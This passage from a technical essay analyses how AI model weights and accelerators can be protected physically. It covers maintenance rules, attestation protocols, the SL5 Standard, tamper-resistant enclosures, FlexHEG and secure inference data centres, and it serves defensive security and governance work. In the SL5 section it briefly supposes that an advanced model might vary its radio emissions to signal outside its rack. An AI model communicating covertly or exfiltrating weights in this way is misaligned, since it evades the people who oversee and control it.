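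3. Two technicians enter the room and open the server. The alarm goes off and the log records it, but the guards don't come, because the opening matches the approval.
4. One technician replaces the module while the other watches and photographs the board before and after.
5. A third person compares the photographs with a reference picture. The server restarts, attests again and receives new keys.

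If somebody opens the server at 10:40, or opens the one next to it, the guards respond as they would to a break-in.

Clearing the server first is the most valuable step, because it leaves no weights to steal while the lid is off. The remaining danger is that a technician leaves something behind. Re-attestation would detect altered firmware or an accelerator with the wrong identity, but not an interposer. The second technician would have to notice that, or someone would have to spot it in the photographs, and the board used in the DDRop attack is small enough to miss.

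A two-person rule makes bribery harder, but by how much depends on who chooses the pairs. Suppose 2 of 100 technicians work for a foreign state. If technicians work alone, one of the two does 2% of the repairs. If the operator picks pairs at random, the chance that a given repair goes to both of them is

$$\frac{2}{100} \times \frac{1}{99} = \frac{1}{4{,}950}.$$

At 55 repairs a day, that still happens about once every three months. A patient state can wait that long, especially if it can use any server running the model. If technicians can choose their own partners, the two can work together on the first day. The operator should therefore pair people at random and choose the inspector from a different team. Reducing the number of repairs in the most sensitive rooms would also help, for example by leaving a server with one failed fan alone until it needs a larger repair.

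### What cloud providers and Apple publish

Large cloud providers offer some evidence of whose machine a customer is using. Much of it relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a machine started with and signs the record. A virtual TPM does the same in software for a virtual machine. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) reports that Google signs the certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud, while Microsoft's attestation service checks the hardware's evidence and issues its own token. Sakurai describes an AMD option that lets a registered cloud provider's machines sign their attestation reports with a key AMD certifies for that provider, instead of the chip's own key.

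These methods identify the provider but give no information about the last repair. They also vary between companies. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider them sufficient when the customer has a contract with the provider, but not when the people involved are strangers.

Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, the service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of a server's components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. It checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server gets a certificate for its keys only after these steps, and a user's device won't send data to a server without a valid one.

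Together, these measures cover several gaps in the server's protection. The images provide a reference from before shipment, which the buyer in the earlier example lacked. The tamper switch protects the server in transit, and the guarded building makes up for the limits of a simple switch once the server arrives. But Apple's customers have to take much of this on trust. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that Apple's process doesn't let an independent third party verify the hardware's integrity. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on management's assertion that its controls over the provisioning of these servers were effective in the year to 30 April 2026. SOC 3 reports leave out the detailed tests and results, so outsiders can't examine the evidence behind the opinion.

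Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that the company is working with Google and NVIDIA to run new workloads on Google Cloud, its first use of other companies' data centres for the service. Previously, Apple designed the chips, inspected the servers and controlled the building. Google's staff will presumably service the new machines, so users will have to trust more companies, though it may also be harder for any one of them to cheat unnoticed.

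### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for guarding AI servers against a foreign state. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, came out in March 2026 from the SL5 Task Force. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force aims to let US AI companies reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

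It divides a site into Red Zones, which may contain protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to that information. Red Zones follow ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside, so the technician in the maintenance example couldn't photograph the board with an ordinary phone.

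Only people with the highest of five company clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair staff, needs a continuous escort with that clearance, and the company logs what they do. Keeping two such people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays. A site with hourly hardware failures would need many more.

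Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or within 15 if they are locked in approved containers. A running server holds readable weights outside an approved container, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies. An intruder needs minutes to install an interposer and must also shut down and restart the server. Someone who sets off the alarm at the door therefore probably won't finish in time, but an authorised pair of technicians doesn't set off that alarm.

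The servers that hold the most valuable models also need shielded racks, because their radio emissions can reveal what they are computing. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so this reduces a signal's power by a factor of

$$10^{100/10} = 10 \text{ billion}.$$

With 100 decibels of shielding, a 1-watt signal inside the rack would be 0.1 nanowatts outside. The draft leaves open whether that much shielding is necessary. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its emissions to communicate with the outside. The shielding doesn't protect against someone who opens the rack to repair a server.

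These servers form what the draft calls Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network with direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft doesn't set a figure, but at 1 megabit per second, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 93 days. People must carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted drives, so the limit shifts some of the risk from the network to people with physical access. The cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted.

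In addition to the building's protection, the draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory. Earlier practice often sealed only the small circuit that holds the keys. Sensors must detect tampering, and the response may include erasing the data, but the draft leaves the mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. It also requires encrypted links between accelerators, physical inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, and anti-tamper measures during chip manufacture.

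This two-layer approach makes sense because a corrupt technician can get past the guards but would still face the tamper protection. But companies can't yet buy that protection. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, and warn that buyers have to influence a chip's design years in advance.

Safeguards that rely on people also have weaknesses. A company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft says that government involvement may be necessary. The company's chief security officer or site manager also certifies that the site meets the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It may when a company is protecting its own weights, since the company would bear the loss, but it's much less convincing for a regulator who wants to rely on the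 company's logs.

### NIST's draft leaves out the building

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, Special Publication 800-239, also divides an AI data centre into zones, but by function. The four are a computing zone, a storage zone, an access zone for users and outside connections, and a management zone. They can share a room, so a technician there could physically reach all four.

The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, but it does discuss some threats from those areas. Insiders may abuse their access, and the draft counts AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously. Suppliers may install backdoors. Malicious firmware can survive a disk replacement, and an attacker who controls a server's management controller can change the server's start-up settings. An accelerator that doesn't clear its memory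 between jobs may expose one customer's data to the next.

The draft describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to protect their data from the operator, model owners want to protect their weights from both users and the operator, and the operator worries about malicious code from its customers. The draft proposes confidential computing as part of the solution and says that it isolates data from data centre operators too. This is true if the operator attacks through software, but not if the operator fits an interposer. NIST took public comments until 25 September 2026, and the final version would be more useful if it stated this limit.

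### Can a remote customer check where a machine stands?

A customer who accepts that confidential computing needs a guarded building still has to know whether the machine is in one. Attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a protocol that adds evidence from the building's owner. The owner certifies the TPM in each of its servers, and the protocol ties that TPM to the customer's confidential virtual machine. On a server that the customer rents whole, it works as follows:

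1. At start-up, the server records its firmware, operating system and virtual-machine software in its TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number.
4. The confidential virtual machine returns its TDX report, which includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. It also returns a statement signed by the virtual TPM. Both answers are tied to the random number.
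5. The customer checks the signatures back to Intel and the building's owner, then checks that the hash matches the key and that the two records of the virtual machine's start-up agree.

The last check is meant to catch an operator who runs the virtual machine on a computer at home and relays the TPM's answers from a rented cloud server. Start-up records alone wouldn't expose this, because two servers with identical software produce identical records. The owner's certificate identifies the server, and the embedded hash links the virtual machine to it.

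The evidence is weaker when the provider manages the whole software stack, because the customer relies on the provider to run the virtual TPM honestly. The statement can also reveal the server's region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest doing the comparison inside the virtual machine and sending out only the result.

The mathematical proof that the protocol binds a workload to its location assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. The memory-bus attacks that motivated the protocol can break that assumption. Someone who has extracted the Intel key from a machine at home could try to put the hash of a genuine cloud server's key into a forged TDX report. To rule this out, the customer would also have to check that the processor named in the report belongs to the same server as the TPM.

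TEE Anchor, Sakurai's protocol, starts from the processor instead and doesn't need a TPM. Every processor it supports has a unique chip number, which appears in its attestation report or in the certificates that the manufacturer issues for it. The organisation that manages the machine does the following once:

1. It checks the manufacturer's signature and reads the chip number.
2. It signs a certificate containing the chip number and the type of TEE.
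3. It publishes the certificate.

The customer then does this for each attestation:

1. Check the attestation report as usual.
2. Check the organisation's certificate and, optionally, its list of revoked certificates.
3. Compare the chip number in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence.

A stolen Intel key doesn't help an attacker here, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the machine it came from. If he forges a report with the key from his own machine, the report still carries that machine's chip number, and the organisation never issued a certificate for that number.

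In Sakurai's tests, checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds to attestation. He contrasts this with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues reported for a TPM's signed statement. The difference hardly matters for a server that attests once at start-up. TEE Anchor's support for Intel, AMD and Arm processors matters more, although he tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

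Other schemes use similar identifiers. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a list of its Intel machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register that links chip numbers to places. Members may have to witness the addition of a machine in person, and a majority must approve it. One member, zkVerify (2025), describes a registration procedure with random challenges and live attestation checks. A sixth machine was due to follow within weeks, whereas a large AI data centre has tens of thousands of servers. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added a check for Google's certificates to its attestation software, so the certificates already have some use outside Google.

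| Scheme | Whom the customer trusts | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud protocol | The makers of the processor and TPM, and the building's owner for physical security and honest certificates | Tampering inside the building or before delivery, and forged processor reports |
| TEE Anchor | The processor's maker and the organisation that signs the certificate | Tampering inside the organisation or before delivery, and attacks by the host's software |
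| Intel's ownership endorsements | Intel and the owner | The same as TEE Anchor |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The processor's maker and a majority of the members | Tampering or removal after the members have checked the machine |

These schemes all rely on somebody's statement that a particular processor or TPM is in a particular organisation's care, and none of them measures the machine's location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how a dishonest operator can take a certified server out of the building and attack it elsewhere, while it continues to produce valid proofs until the certificate expires or the provider updates its inventory. A server removed ten days into a one-year certificate would have 355 days left. Daily certificates would cut this to a day at most if the organisation is honest and notices that the server is missing, but a dishonest organisation can renew the certificate.

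Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider has little reason to use its physical access against a customer, because it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is plausible for most data but less reassuring for the weights of a leading AI model, since several large cloud providers develop competing models and a government could force a provider to cooperate.

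The same approach could extend to a customer's premises. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify a machine there based on its attestation, a tamper-evident enclosure and records from intrusion sensors. However, the authority's inspectors would leave after the first visit, so the certificate would then be only as reliable as the enclosure.

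## Can an AI accelerator be sealed?

Nobody yet sells a sealed enclosure for an AI accelerator, so a certificate for a machine on a customer's premises would have little basis. Even for small devices, the choice is narrow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, counts four devices on sale in April 2025 with the highest rating for physical protection, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. An accelerator is harder to seal than a hardware security module (HSM) because it gives off far more heat, needs much faster links, and holds secrets in hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Its parts also fail too often for an owner to seal the case permanently.

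### Why an HSM's enclosure doesn't scale up

NVIDIA's newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The server maker Supermicro announced its first shipments of the rack in September 2026. The rack has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two host processors, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

| | One GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
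| HBM | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Speed of HBM | About 22 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| NVLink | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Network ports | 0.4 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s |
| Power | Over 1 kW expected | About 190–230 kW (estimate) |

The memory figures come from Lambda, a cloud provider, and the NVLink speed per GPU comes from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA lists at least 144 network ports per rack at 800 gigabits per second. NVLink speeds usually count both directions, so the port figures in the table do too.

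The power figures are less certain. NVIDIA publishes no power figure for the rack, according to the cloud company Spheron, so the table uses an estimate from 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. NVIDIA plans 100 MW for a site with 40,000 of these GPUs. That is 2.5 kW per GPU including everything else on the site, or 180 kW for a rack of 72, so the estimate is roughly right but may be a little high.

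All this power turns into heat, which has to get through the enclosure. If a layer of thickness $d$, area $A$ and thermal conductivity $k$ carries a heat flow $P$, the temperature difference across it is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,d}{k\,A}.$$

Suppose a designer presses a plastic mesh foil against a chip with an area of 16 cm². The foil is 0.1 mm thick and has a thermal conductivity of 0.2 W/(m·K). These values are assumed but realistic. In an HSM whose processor gives off 25 watts, the foil would make the chip about 8 °C hotter. With an accelerator at 1,000 watts, it would add over 300 °C and ruin the chip.

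The designer can put the cooling plate inside the enclosure instead, so that only the coolant pipes cross the boundary. A rack that gives off 210 kW needs about 5 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. An attacker could insert a probe through pipes large enough to carry that flow. Petrie and Aarne suggest a barrier that lets liquid through but not tools, or a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers heat through the wall to an outside loop. For air cooling, they suggest a metal foam that blocks any straight path, with radio sensors to monitor its shape.

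The sensors also have to work at higher temperatures. NVIDIA designed the rack to be fully liquid-cooled and says that it can use water at 45 °C, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 '베라 루빈' 시대 임박…고전력에 서버·클라우드 판 바뀐다* (2026). That is too warm for IBM's 4765 coprocessor, but within the range in which Immler and colleagues tested their PUF covers.

Fast links are easier to deal with, because encryption can protect data outside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. On an H100, this would use about 3% of the chip's computing capacity for NVLink and 11% for all traffic to and from HBM. A Rubin GPU can perform 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so the share for its HBM would be

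$$\frac{22 \times 10^{12} \times 75}{17.5 \times 10^{15}} \approx 9\%,$$

and about 1.5% for NVLink. Dedicated circuits could do the work without slowing the model down. Encrypted HBM would let an alarm erase a 32-byte key instead of 288 GB, and 9% is a high price for that but not an absurd one.

Repairs are the remaining difficulty. Assuming 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed tray of four has a 19% chance of losing at least one within a year. A sealed rack of 72 has a 97% chance, and after four years it would have lost about 13 accelerators.

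### Where should the boundary go?

The enclosure can surround a single chip package, a whole building or anything in between. The table uses the Rubin rack as its example and assumes a board with two GPUs and one host processor.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What may be plaintext inside | Repairs | GPUs one alarm disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | NVLink, host link, power and heat | Weights in HBM | Replace the package or its board | 1 |
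| Board | NVLink, network, power and coolant | Also the host's memory and its link to the GPUs | Replace the board | 2 |
| Tray | The same, with 14.4 TB/s of NVLink traffic | Also traffic between the boards | Swap the tray and open it at a trusted site | 4 |
| Rack | Network, power and coolant | Also all NVLink traffic | Open it on site, or leave failed parts in place | 72 |
| Building | Outside connections, staff and spare parts | Everything | Staff work inside | Up to all of them, such as 40,000 |

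A security boundary around only the accelerator chip leaves less for a probe to reach. Tampering with the chip's logic would probably require laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. But the host's memory modules remain outside the boundary, where someone can fit an interposer to read the data passing through. A chip-level boundary is therefore sufficient only if the accelerator fetches and decrypts the weights itself, as Thiergart and colleagues require in the SL5 Standard.

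A rack-level boundary encloses the memory modules and the NVLink cables, and about a ninth as much data crosses it as moves over NVLink inside. But someone who defeats one enclosure gains access to 72 GPUs, and a larger surface has more places for flaws. Since some of the rack's GPUs will fail every year, the owner would have to open it regularly or buy spare GPUs and seal them in. Petrie and Aarne compare such spares to the extra cells in a solid-state drive. They expect spares to work better in a rack like NVIDIA's, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a dead chip obstructs the paths its neighbours use.

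For a machine held by an adversary, sealing the tray looks like the best compromise. The tray contains the host processors and their memory, technicians can replace it as a unit, and Rubin already encrypts the NVLink traffic that leaves it. Because its shape is standard, designers would also not have to fit a mesh around every new chip. However, an alarm in one tray still interrupts any job that runs across the whole rack, and NVIDIA promotes the rack as a single giant GPU.

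### A thousand false alarms a year

Suppose an operator has 100,000 sealed units and each raises one false alarm per 100 years. The fleet then has

$$\frac{100{,}000}{100} = 1{,}000$$

false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. That is as many as 10,000 servers would raise if each had one every ten years, so a larger fleet can cancel out the gain from much better sensors.

If each sealed unit raises one false alarm per century, sealing 100,000 accelerators individually would lead to 1,000 false alarms a year, each disabling one accelerator. Sealing them in 25,000 trays of four would reduce the alarms to 250 a year, and sealing them in racks of 72 would reduce them to about 14, but false alarms would still disable about 1,000 accelerators a year in total. This assumes that a rack raises false alarms no more often than a single accelerator, although it needs more sensors. Petrie and Aarne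 propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, to avoid a single point of failure. If a unit has ten such sensors, each can raise only one false alarm per 1,000 years for the unit to stay at one per century.

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the accelerators are doing. If all 100,000 work on one training run, a false alarm stops the run about every nine hours. A developer that saves the model every hour loses half an hour of work each time on average, or nearly 6% of the year. If 5% of the accelerators fail each year for ordinary reasons, those failures would interrupt the run five times as often, so the developer needs a quick way to restart it anyway. When the accelerators answer users' requests independently, losing one for a day hardly matters.

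An average also doesn't show whether false alarms happen all at once. A cooling failure, an earthquake or a faulty firmware update could set off thousands of sensors in the same minute. The operator faces a week of inspections if the response only erases keys, but may lose the whole site if it destroys the hardware. A destructive response therefore gives saboteurs a reason to cause such an event on purpose.

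### Three designs

Three recent proposals put the boundary in different places and serve different purposes.

| Design | What is inside the boundary | Main purpose | Published timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG (April 2025) | One or more accelerators and a processor that checks their use | Prove or enforce how the owner uses them | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into the accelerator |
| Secure weight module (July 2026) | The weights and an accelerator that can only run models | Keep the weights from anyone who holds the device | Several years |
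| Secure inference data centre (August 2026) | A whole facility | Keep the weights from foreign states | Possible with existing technology, in RAND's view |

### FlexHEG: an inspector inside the case

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, come from a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design adds a small guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure keeps the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false information. In the more robust version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into the accelerator, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock.

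Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 accelerators. The process could go like this:

1. The developer declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its accelerator's partners. Depending on the rules, it may first need an outside body to approve the cluster.
3. It creates a session key, encrypts it for those partners and sends it to them. Accelerators that aren't on the list can't read the traffic.
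4. During training, the guarantee processors count operations and combine their totals.
5. At the end, they sign a certificate that the run stayed within the limit. The developer can show this to others without revealing the model.

If the run exceeds the limit, the interlock can stop passing data, which enforces the rule without damaging anything. The guarantee processor can be small. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell GPU, which takes computing power equal to about 0.5% of the GPU's.

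The quickest way to add an interlock is to replace the network card, since Amazon already uses its own cards in NVIDIA's racks. NVLink traffic inside a rack doesn't pass through the network card, so a developer could hide a job that fits on the rack's 72 GPUs. This may be acceptable for a limit on very large runs, because a Rubin rack would need about two and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even at its theoretical peak for 8-bit calculations.

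Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator is safer but takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years from when they start work to change all the leading designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for training leading models. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034, well after the original goal of deployment by 2027.

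The enclosure is the least developed part. A PUF enclosure could withhold firmware that the accelerator needs, but a single leaked copy of that firmware might unlock every device. To disable the chip permanently, Petrie and Aarne suggest a capacitor that sends a destructive voltage through it, one-time switches inside it, or a reactive material on its surface. They concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

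One working prototype reported for flexHEG measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. The destruction tests presented at BSides Las Vegas in August 2025 were also meant to support flexHEG. Their results were mixed and depended heavily on where the charge was placed. A product would also need permits, trained installers and a certified container to protect people nearby. The testers triggered the charge by hand or with a simple circuit, so the tests did not show whether a tamper sensor would set it off at the right time.

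### The secure weight module: an HSM for a model

A flexHEG device supervises a general-purpose accelerator. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a special-purpose device, the secure weight module, which would protect a model's weights the way an HSM protects a key. The weights would enter encrypted, all calculations would happen inside a tamper-resistant boundary, and anyone outside could only send requests and receive answers.

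The accelerator inside would have no operating system, no drivers and no instruction that could copy the weights out. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which could be loaded only once. A separate part would hold the user's input, intermediate results and output. Only fixed circuits would connect the two parts. An independent monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations. Gekker and colleagues argue that a device this simple may be open to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such a proof is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

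A single sealed chip would not have enough memory for the largest models. A 1 TB model needs four accelerators with 288 GB of memory each. The sealed module would have to contain all four or encrypt its links to the accelerators outside it.

The module's interface needs to be designed as carefully as its case. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the module returns only the chosen token, each token can carry at most 17 bits of information. If the module also returns a 16-bit probability for every possible token, as some research tools do, it sends out 200 KB per token. An intruder who had corrupted the module to hide the weights in its output could then extract 1 TB with 5 million tokens, compared with about 470 billion if the module returned only the chosen tokens. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the full probabilities and the model's intermediate reasoning,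 adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They note that HSMs draw on decades of research into which operations are safe to expose, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI models.

Leading firms reportedly estimate that developing tamper resistance against top-priority state operations would take 18 months to 4 years. The complete module also needs a special accelerator, a secure interface and a system for managing keys. It is likely several years away from production, and there appears to be no public prototype. The goal is for the security features to reduce performance by less than 10%.

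The closest product to a secure weight module may be an inference chip by Taalas, which builds one model's weights permanently into the silicon. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, and describes the design as a physical moat around the model. But the weights can't be erased when tampering is detected, so a hostile owner can take as long as needed to dissolve the package and photograph the circuits layer by layer. A secure weight module needs to combine the chip's narrow purpose with erasable memory.

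Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked the module eighth in importance among their priorities but didn't place it among the ten most cost-effective. Confidential computing, which developers can already buy, ranked fourth in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments to AI companies. The conflict of interest they disclose mainly concerns the paper's advice on audits and testing, and bears less on the module.

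### Sealing the building instead

If no one can yet seal an accelerator against a state, a developer can instead put ordinary accelerators in a highly secure building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run trained models and are meant to reach Security Level 5. Each facility is divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A simple diode has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software error can make it send data back. The protocols between the parts are small enough to be formally verified.

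Questions must still get in and answers must still get out, so an intruder who had corrupted the inner part could try to hide data in the answers. RAND's remedy is to remove everything the facility doesn't need. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer and Young, shows what this can involve. It describes a centre with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible, whose users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

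These restrictions also make repairs safer. A centre that can stop for a day doesn't need a technician overnight, and can leave failed parts to be dealt with in one closely supervised visit. But a company that serves millions of users or updates its model every week couldn't work this way. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND says such a centre could be built today with proven technology, but it also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so the claim is best read as applying to the components rather than the complete centre. In 2024 RAND judged Security Level 5 to be out of reach, but this doesn't contradict the newer claim because it concerned companies that want to use their models freely. Like any guarded building, the centre protects the weights for its operators but gives outsiders no reason to trust those operators.

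*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that hash all traffic on every wire between an AI cluster and the outside world. An outside auditor can later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data, which a separate facility checks against the work the operator declared. A gateway removes signals that the operator could hide in the timing or headers of messages. The operator could still train a forbidden model, but would find it hard to send it out unnoticed. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explains that inspectors don't need to monitor individual accelerators because the link to the outside world is a chokepoint.

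Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, which suggests that nobody had built one by June 2026. Somebody could also bypass the wires by carrying a drive out the door. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats guards and inspections as a prerequisite for a similar scheme. But the scheme can use existing AI hardware and parts already on sale, and the inspectors don't have to examine the inside of any chip.

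### When is evidence enough?

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler than one that reacts to tampering. It needs no battery, and a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of an accelerator. Whether it is enough depends on what the enclosure is for.

| Purpose | Is evidence enough? |
|---|---|
| Trusting records of past use | Yes, if somebody inspects the device before relying on them |
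| Keeping weights secret | No, because the thief keeps the copy |
| Holding an owner to a rule about future use | Only if the owner fears discovery |

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary wants to cheat while remaining a respected member of the agreement, so the risk of discovery deters it. An overt adversary no longer cares about being discovered. If a state leaves a treaty and immediately opens all its accelerators, the other parties learn nothing new from the broken seals. To enforce the agreement against such a state, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor.

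To detect covert tampering, inspectors could use the seals and continuously running cameras they already use to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but opening and resealing thousands of accelerators in view of a camera is much harder than doing it to one.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can't examine 100,000 units, and often they don't have to. If the owner has opened 1% of the units and the inspectors pick 300 at random, each pick has a 99% chance of being intact. The chance of finding at least one opened unit is

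$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%,$$

provided the inspection always recognises tampering. The number of inspections depends very strongly on how many units the owner has opened.

| Units opened out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Sampling works against an owner who wants to train a large model secretly, because that takes thousands of accelerators. It is nearly useless against weight theft, because opening one unit may be enough. This is another reason why weights need a tamper response and records of training may not.

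Inspection can also give wrong results. If it detects only half of the opened units it examines, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of intact units, 300 checks produce about three false accusations, and an owner who did open a unit can claim to be falsely accused too.

The owner must not be able to influence which units are selected or know the selection in advance. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol when two parties who distrust each other need a random number, and the same method could select the units. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, which are combined to produce the result. Neither side can control the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The owner should then have only minutes to present the selected unit, so that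 there is no time to swap it for an intact one.

### Objections and replies

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a seal that added 1–2% to the total cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with strong support at the top. For an accelerator assumed to cost $40,000, that is between $400 and $8,000. These figures estimate what buyers might tolerate, and nobody will know the real price until someone designs an enclosure that can handle the heat. Gekker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reserving their module for the most sensitive uses, where compatibility and price matter less.

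A related complaint is that the owner can't repair sealed hardware and a false alarm may ruin it. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure help with failures. False alarms are a bigger worry, and the designers have no field data on them. It would be reasonable to start with enclosures that erase keys and can return to service after an inspection, and to add permanent disablement only after several years of experience with the sensors.

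Sealing can also make everyone more dependent on the chip's manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can build a guarantee processor into the accelerator or sign new firmware for it. To reduce this dependence, Petrie and Aarne propose the replaceable network card and an interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box. To guard against a dishonest supplier, they would publish the guarantee processor's design, or install three processors from different makers and follow the majority. Gekker and colleagues leave open who should hold the keys to a secure weight module, but they say the question needs an early answer because it affects policy as well as engineering. In today's TEEs, the hardware vendor holds the keys by default.

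No enclosure stops a customer from copying a model through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The copy isn't exact, but it may be good enough for the thief. Gekker and colleagues say that preventing distillation is an open problem for many uses, and that their module can't provide its full benefit until the problem is solved. Limiting the number and detail of the answers slows distillation, but it also makes the model less useful to honest customers. Distillation is easier to prevent in RAND's data centre, because a small group of known users can do without a public interface. Sealing still helps, because a thief who steals the weights gets the complete model at once and can remove its safeguards with a little additional training.

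Owners may fear losing control of their machines. A foreign government could use a sealed processor that monitors every calculation to spy on them, and one that can disable the accelerator as a weapon. In *flexHEG*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Davidad presents a design that keeps the owner's data confidential and the hardware available, and doesn't allow covert surveillance. He cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, which he says showed between 2013 and 2017 that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. Petrie and Aarne add that the checks happen inside the device, and that the owner decides whether to show anyone the certificate.

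Publishing the design is a good answer to the fear of spying, if the owner can verify that the chip inside matches it. The fear of losing control is harder to dispel because the device is meant to limit the owner. Under flexHEG, a quorum of parties named in advance can change the rules after the sale, including the rules for future changes. An owner should therefore insist on a veto over updates, and a treaty partner will want one too.
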